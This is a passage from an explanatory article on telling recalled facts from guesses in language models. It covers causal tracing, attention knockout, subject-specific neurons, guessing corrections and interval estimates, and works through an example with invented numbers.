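The audit doesn't show that GPT-2 XL guessed the other 60%, since the model may have stored a fact even when a cue was available. The name filter flagged 175 of the 205 people it could check, which suggests that it is very broad. It accepts any of the model's top ten answers and uses the person's full name, so it may also flag people the model recognises.

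In the table, the filters flagged 47% of the answers about the 365 obscure subjects, only slightly more than the 41% for popular subjects. They should have flagged most of the answers about obscure subjects if GPT-2 XL had guessed nearly all of them from cues the filters can detect. Either the filters missed many cues, as Saynova and colleagues believe, or the model had learned more about obscure subjects than the popularity threshold implies.

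Another test gives more direct evidence for a smaller group of prompts. The researchers added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name and measured how much this lowered the probability of the answer. For 22 prompts, the probability rose. Several of these ended in "is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam". For another 37, the probability fell by less than 40%. One of those ended in "professionally plays the sport of ice", which leaves little doubt about the next word. In these cases the model's answer hardly depended on the subject.

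The audit also found eight prompts with "not" in them. In one, the expertise of a medical association is *not* in the field of "medicine", which the set counts as a correct answer.

### Tracing an answer through the network

The main purpose of PRISM was to find out whether the four classes look different inside a model. Saynova and colleagues used two methods that change part of the network and measure the effect on the answer. The first, causal tracing, has three steps:

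1. Run the prompt normally, and record the model's internal states and the probability of its answer.
2. Run it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually makes the answer less likely.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original state at one token in one layer, and see how much of the lost probability returns.

The share that returns is

recovery = (P restored − P noisy) / |P normal − P noisy|.

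If the answer's probability is 0.6 normally, 0.1 with noise, and 0.4 after restoring one state, then restoring that state recovers 0.3 of the 0.5 lost, or 60%. That state must carry much of the information the answer depends on.

The second method, attention knockout, stops the last token of the prompt from drawing on chosen earlier words. The model predicts its answer at that token, so blocking words shows which ones the prediction depends on. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time. The table gives the largest effects they report.

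| Class | Where restoring a state helps most | Fall in probability without access to the subject | Fall without access to the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | Late layers, at the prompt's last token | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic recall | No single place stands out | Little or none | 20% |
| Generic text | Late layers, at the prompt's last token | 7% | 50% |

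The exact-recall results support an earlier theory that the middle MLP layers retrieve stored information when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. Guesses depend about equally on the subject and on the rest of the sentence.

Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 examples of exact recall with 340 of heuristic recall and 330 of guesswork. The average again peaked in the middle layers at the subject's last token, although 67% of the sample wasn't exact recall. The peak was weaker when every example counted equally than when high-probability examples dominated the average. A researcher who saw only this average could easily conclude that the whole sample was recall. The experiment doesn't prove that earlier studies made this mistake, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

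For heuristic recall, blocking GPT-2 XL's access to the subject had a puzzling effect. The answer's probability fell only slightly when the answer was based on a name, and it rose when the answer was based on wording. If the model answers "Japan" because of the name Hirashima Hideyoshi, blocking access to that name should make "Japan" much less likely. Perhaps other words in the prompt already carried information about the name, as Chughtai and colleagues saw in a Pythia model. Saynova and colleagues say that the weak effects need further analysis. Until they are explained, a small effect from blocking the subject isn't good evidence that an answer didn't come from the name.

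### Classifying answers by their internal pattern

If the classes have distinct patterns, a tester might be able to classify a new answer by its pattern alone. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network on the causal-tracing results for 750 examples of each class. It assigned new examples to the right class 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% by chance.

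For GPT-2 XL, the classifier correctly labelled 180 of 250 examples of exact recall. It also labelled 28 of 250 heuristic answers and 15 of 250 guesses as exact recall. The label would be less reliable in a test where recall is rare. Suppose a model recalls 200 facts and answers another 800 questions using heuristics. At these rates, the classifier would label 144 of the recalled facts and about 90 of the heuristic answers as exact recall, so nearly four in ten of its exact-recall labels would be wrong.

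The accuracy may also be overstated. GPT-2 XL's examples of exact recall come from only 191 facts, so different wordings of the same fact could have ended up in both the training and test sets unless the researchers split the data by fact.

A more serious problem is that exact recall uses popular subjects, guesswork uses obscure ones, and heuristic recall uses invented ones. The classifier may have learned to recognise how familiar the subject is, using the internal signals that Ferrando and colleagues found. Some of the differences in the table above could therefore come from the subjects rather than from how the model answered. The model's confidence also differs between classes. When Saynova and colleagues repeated causal tracing on the answers with the lowest probabilities, the last token mattered more.

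One control would be to train the same classifier to separate popular subjects from obscure ones, using only stable answers with no detected cue. If it did this as well as it separates the four classes, its success on those classes would be weak evidence that it detects recall.

A stronger test would use the same subject throughout. LMEnt makes this possible because Gottesman and colleagues saved thousands of intermediate versions of their models and recorded when each subject appeared in training. A tester could trace the same question before a person had appeared in training and again after the model had learned the fact. Cues in the name or wording couldn't explain a change in the pattern, since both would stay the same, but general progress in training might. Comparing the change with that for people who still hadn't appeared in training would help to separate the effect of learning the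 fact from that of general progress.

### Wrong answers that look like recall

Later work suggests that the internal pattern for exact recall can also occur with wrong answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions based on Wikidata. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if it depended on the subject more than right answers did on average, and an unassociated error otherwise. One associated error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has strong links to.

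Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The right answers and the associated errors depended on the same parts of the network. The researchers acknowledge that blocking attention was bound to show some similarity between these two groups, since they had used it to sort the errors. But they saw the same pattern when they disturbed the subject's internal states or the state at the last token, neither of which they had used for sorting.

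| Method of telling errors from right answers in Llama 3 8B | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the last token's state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Classifier on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views separated right answers from associated errors no better than chance, because both were most common for popular subjects. In the most popular group, 52% of answers were right and 14% were associated errors, compared with 5% and 1% in the least popular group. PRISM's popularity test would therefore accept many answers produced by association. The requirement that the answer be correct removes the errors, but not the cases where the strongest association happens to be the right answer.

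Name cues also limit what a tester can learn from a model's attention to the subject. Cheang and colleagues count every right answer as a recalled fact, without checking whether the model could have guessed it from the name. Blocking attention to a name hides both the person's identity and any cue in the name, so a large effect doesn't show which one the model used.

### Neurons that respond to one subject

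Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for a part of the network that responds to the subject's identity. For each of 200 popular subjects, they gave a model many prompts about different aspects of the subject, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and found the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently.

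The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B. Reversing the effect of the neuron for Barack Obama lowered the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons tested, suppressing the neuron reduced recall of its own subject without disrupting the model in general.

Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse, replacing the subject's name with "X" and activating that subject's neuron. They tested 109 questions for which the right answer was among the model's top five when the name was present. Activating the right neuron brought the answer back into the top five for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for another subject's neuron. The 63.3% figure may be somewhat high, because they chose the activation strength separately for each subject.

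The neurons seem to respond to more than spelling. A subject's top-ranked neuron usually stayed the same when Obama's name was misspelled, when the FBI's name was written in full or as initials, and when Paris was written in different scripts. But the neurons aren't always specific to one subject. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid shared a neuron, as did Japan and the Empire of Japan. The effects were much weaker in other model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 40 neurons passed the suppression test, and activating them worked for just five subjects.

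These experiments test whether a neuron gives the model access to a subject, not whether an answer is recalled or guessed. A neuron for Jean Marais might carry the fact that he spoke French, or only that his name sounds French. Suppressing the neuron while leaving the name in the prompt could still help with the problem of different subjects in PRISM. If the model could no longer name Marais's films but still gave French as his native language, the name alone was probably enough to produce that answer.

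## From raw accuracy to an estimate of knowledge: a worked case

A tester who runs several controls gets several baselines and must turn them into one estimate. The example below does this for native language, using only invented numbers.

The tester asks a model for the native languages of 1,000 people, and it gets 620 right. French is the most common language in the group, with 300 native speakers. When the tester replaces the names with a generic word, the model answers "English", which is right for 280 people. The tester also pairs each person with an invented one whose name carries the same cues. In 450 pairs, the model's answer about the invented person matches the real person's language.

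| Baseline (invented numbers) | Guess rate (g) | Estimated share known (k), from 62% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "French" | 30% | 46% |
| Question without its subject | 28% | 47% |
| Matched invented subjects | 45% | 31% |

### Why the baselines don't add up

Removing one kind of guess after another removes too much. Subtracting all three baselines from 62% gives −41%. Applying the guessing formula twice, first with 30% and then with 45%, gives an estimate that the model knows about 1% of the facts.

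Both calculations remove some of the same guesses more than once. A French speaker called Jean counts towards the majority baseline and probably towards the invented-subject baseline too. The questions about invented people keep the original wording and still let the model favour common answers, so the 45% already includes the effects of both.

The tester should use a single guess rate, g, from the control that leaves in the most cues, which here is the 45% from invented subjects. Counting a question as guessable if any baseline gets it right would be a mistake. "French" is right for Daniel Ceccaldi, and "Italian" would be right for an Italian with the same name, but a guesser has to give the same answer for both.

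### Three estimates from the same answers

The names suggest the right language for 700 of the people and a wrong one for the other 300. None of the 300 speaks French or English, so the model's most common answers are always wrong for them. All 450 matches for invented partners come from the 700.

| Facts (invented numbers) | Right | Matches for invented partners | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|
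| 700 cue-consistent | 560 (80%) | 450 (64%) | 44% |
| 300 cue-conflicting | 60 (20%) | 0 | 20% |
| All 1,000, corrected by group | 620 (62%) | 450 (45%) | 37% |
| All 1,000, pooled | 620 (62%) | 450 (45%) | 31% |

The pooled estimate of 31% relies on the assumption that the model is equally likely to know a fact whether or not the name suggests the answer. The split makes this doubtful, because if the model knew 31% of each group, it should have got about 93 of the 300 cue-conflicting facts right, but it got 60.

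Correcting each group separately drops that assumption and gives 37%. This estimate relies on the invented partners, because the 44% for the first group is right only if the model really guesses 64% of those answers.

A third estimate, 20%, assumes that the cue-conflicting facts are typical of all 1,000. The model would then know 140 of the 700 cue-consistent facts and must have guessed 420 of the other 560 correctly, a guess rate of 75%. The guess rate from the invented partners would then be 11 points too low.

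With a chat model, refusals could easily cause this gap. If the model declined to answer questions about 100 of the 700 invented people, it matched on 450 of the other 600, or 75%. So the first thing to check is the model's refusal rate for invented people and for obscure real ones.

Two further tests would help to choose between 37% and 20%:

- The tester can measure g on real people whom the model can't have read about, such as those who became known after its training data ends. About 200 of them with telling names should usually be enough to distinguish 64% from 75%.
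- The tester can compare the two groups on occupation, which names rarely reveal. A much lower score for the cue-conflicting group would support 37%, and similar scores would support 20%.

Alternatively, the model may have stored 44% of the facts in each group, but misleading names may have kept it from using some of them. In that case, it stored 132 of the 300 cue-conflicting facts and failed to use 72 of those. A score well above 20% on questions about the same people under familiar aliases that don't hint at a language would support this explanation.

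### When the known facts are the guessable ones

The pooled formula goes wrong whenever knowledge and guessability are related. In an extreme case, names give away half of the answers with certainty and never help with the rest. Suppose the model knows 40% of the facts:

| Which facts the model knows | Accuracy | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Only guessable ones | 50% | 0% |
| The same share of both kinds | 70% | 40% |
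| Only unguessable ones | 90% | 80% |

In the first row, the model's knowledge adds nothing to its score, because it would have guessed all of those answers anyway.

To see the size of the error, let kᵢ be the probability that the model knows fact i, and gᵢ the probability that it would guess that fact. Averaging over all the facts gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g) + Cov(kᵢ, gᵢ) / (1 − g),

where the covariance is positive if the model tends to know the facts it could also guess. In the worked case it is 0.032, which adds six points and turns 31% into 37%. Splitting the facts into two groups removes only the error that comes from differences between the groups. Within the 700, the model may still know more about people with very telling names than about those with mildly telling ones.

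Without any assumption about this relationship, the data allow a much wider range. The model got 170 more answers right than its guess rate would produce, so it knows at least 17% of the facts. It can't know more than the 62% it got right. This range still assumes that 45% is the right guess rate.

Long before language models, educational testers corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing by subtracting W / (C − 1) from the number of right answers, where W is the number of wrong answers and C the number of options. Dividing the result by the number of questions gives the guessing formula with g = 1/C, as long as the test-taker answers every question. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible".

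Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, considered "correction for guessing" a misnomer, partly because test-takers can have partial knowledge. Someone who can rule out one of four options on 15 questions, and guesses among the rest, will get about five right. After the correction, they still have about 1⅔ points for questions they couldn't answer. Similarly, a language model that has stored only an actor's Belgian nationality could narrow his language to French or Dutch. It can't do this for an invented counterpart, so the formula would count some of its guesses as known facts.

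### Error bars

The estimate of 20% rests on 300 facts, so it could easily be a few points off by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a share p measured on n independent questions:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.2 and n = 300, the standard error is 2.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 4.5 points, so it runs from 15.5% to 24.5%. Using n = 1,000 would make the interval too narrow, because the other 700 facts provide no direct evidence about this group.

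Newer guidance warns against this formula for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

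[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 60 right answers out of 300, the Wilson interval is 15.9% to 24.9%, almost the same as the simpler formula gives. For six out of 30, it is 10% to 37%, compared with 6% to 34% from the simpler formula. The difference matters most when a count is zero. The invented partners in the cue-conflicting group matched in none of 300 pairs, so the simpler formula would give no uncertainty for their guess rate, while the Wilson interval extends to 1.3%.

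The estimate of k is less certain than accuracy, because g has its own sampling error and the formula divides by 1 − g. An error of one point in accuracy moves k by 1.8 points when g = 0.45 and by 10 points when g = 0.9. The formula is a special case of one that epidemiologists use to correct screening tests for false positives, which correspond to lucky guesses here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the epidemiologists' formula to language models that grade answers.

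Pairing reduces the uncertainty. Miller recommends it for comparing two models on the same questions, because some questions are easy for both and the shared difficulty cancels out. The same reasoning applies to a real person and their invented partner. In the worked case, suppose the pairs turn out like this:

| | Invented partner matches | Invented partner doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the real person | 400 | 220 |
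| Wrong about the real person | 50 | 330 |

The 17-point gap between accuracy and g depends only on the 220 and 50 pairs in which the two results differ. Treating the two sets of questions as paired gives an interval of ±3.0 points, compared with ±4.3 for unrelated samples. For the pooled k of 31%, pairing narrows the interval from about ±7 points to ±5.

### Resampling by subject

Miller considers bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, unnecessary for a simple average. It is useful here because k is a ratio and the data come in pairs. To apply it to the worked case, the tester:

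1. draws 700 people at random from the first group and 300 from the second, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all;
2. keeps everything that belongs to each person drawn, including all the wordings of the question and the answers about the invented partner;
3. recalculates accuracy, g and k;
4. repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

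This should give about ±6 points for the 37% estimate. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow for small test sets, so the method works better with hundreds of subjects than with dozens.

Resampling whole people matters most when there are several questions about each one. Ten wordings for each of the 300 people in the cue-conflicting group would produce 3,000 answers, and treating them as independent would shrink the interval from ±4.5 points to ±1.4. But if the model gives the same answer to every wording, the extra answers add no information. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of paraphrases for this reason. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

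People who share a first name can also form a group. If 40 people in the test set are called Jean, a model that guesses from first names may get them all right or all wrong. Resampling by first name would then be safer than resampling by person.

Averaging several sampled answers to each question also reduces the variance of the accuracy estimate. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, going from one answer to four halves the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does.

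More people and more answers won't remove errors that come from the test's design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that ignoring choices such as the prompt's wording and the model used as a judge made standard errors 53–70% too small in two applications. A tester who uses one wording and one judge should at least repeat part of the test with other wordings and judges.

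All these intervals treat the people in the test as a random sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. If the tester only wants the model's accuracy on these 300 people, and the model always gives the same answers, that accuracy is exactly 20%.

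In the worked case, the choice of assumption affects the estimate more than sampling error does. The three estimates run from 20% to 37%, a wider range than the sampling interval around any one of them. Reporting only "31%, plus or minus 5" would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

### Comparing models and checkpoints

A model with lower accuracy can know more facts if it guesses less successfully. The same can happen with two checkpoints, saved versions of one model from different points in training. These numbers are also invented:

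| | Accuracy | Matches for invented subjects (g) | Estimated share known (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 45% | 31% |
| Model B | 58% | 30% | 40% |
| Earlier checkpoint | 50% | 30% | 29% |
| Later checkpoint | 56% | 44% | 21% |

Model A's accuracy is four points higher than Model B's, which alone would suggest progress, but its estimated knowledge is nine points lower. Between the earlier checkpoint (Model B) and the later one (Model A), the model became better at guessing languages from names and seems to have lost some of the facts it knew.

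Correcting with the majority baseline can't reveal either reversal. The baseline depends only on the answer key, so g is the same for every model, and correcting two models with the same g never changes their order. Zucchet and colleagues could use one no-knowledge baseline throughout training because their invented people had random names. With real names, the tester has to measure g again for each checkpoint.

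*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows, in a related setting, that applying the same correction to two models can make a comparison between them less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but an AI judge made more mistakes about Gemma's answers, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula no longer gave a falsely confident result, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. It was that wide because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. A fact test with a guess rate near 100% would have the same problem.

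The reversal between Models A and B is fairly fragile. If the tester had used a separate sample of 1,000 people for each model, the nine-point difference would have a margin of error of about ±8 points. The reversal also depends on the pooled formula, which assumes that the facts a model knows are as guessable as the ones it doesn't. If the known facts are more guessable for one model, the formula could underestimate how much that model knows. Without that assumption, A could know between 17% and 62% of the facts and B between 28% and 58%, so we can't tell which knows more.

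The 300 cue-conflicting facts provide a check. Suppose A gets 60 right and B gets 90, including 40 that both get right. B then leads by ten percentage points, with a paired interval of about ±5. If both models still have no matches on the invented partners in this group, better guessing from names can't explain B's lead.

### Claims and the controls they need

| Claim | Minimum control | What to report |
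|---|---|---|
| The model does better than someone who knows only the common answers | Majority baseline for each relation | Accuracy, baseline and number of facts for each relation |
| The model uses the subject's name | The same questions without the subject | Accuracy with and without the subject, and how often the answer changes |
| The model knows about k of these facts | Matched invented subjects, with the facts split by cue | Accuracy, g and refusals for each group; k under each assumption, with intervals from resampling by subject |
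| The model knows facts that its cues would get wrong | Cue-conflicting facts with a hand-checked answer key | Share right with a Wilson interval, and how many errors follow the cue |
| One model or checkpoint knows more than another | A separate g for each, from the same real and invented subjects | Both accuracies, both guess rates, and the paired difference in k with its interval |
| A particular text taught the model these facts | A second model trained without the facts, and a third without a random part of the text | Accuracy of all three models, and how the tester removed the facts |
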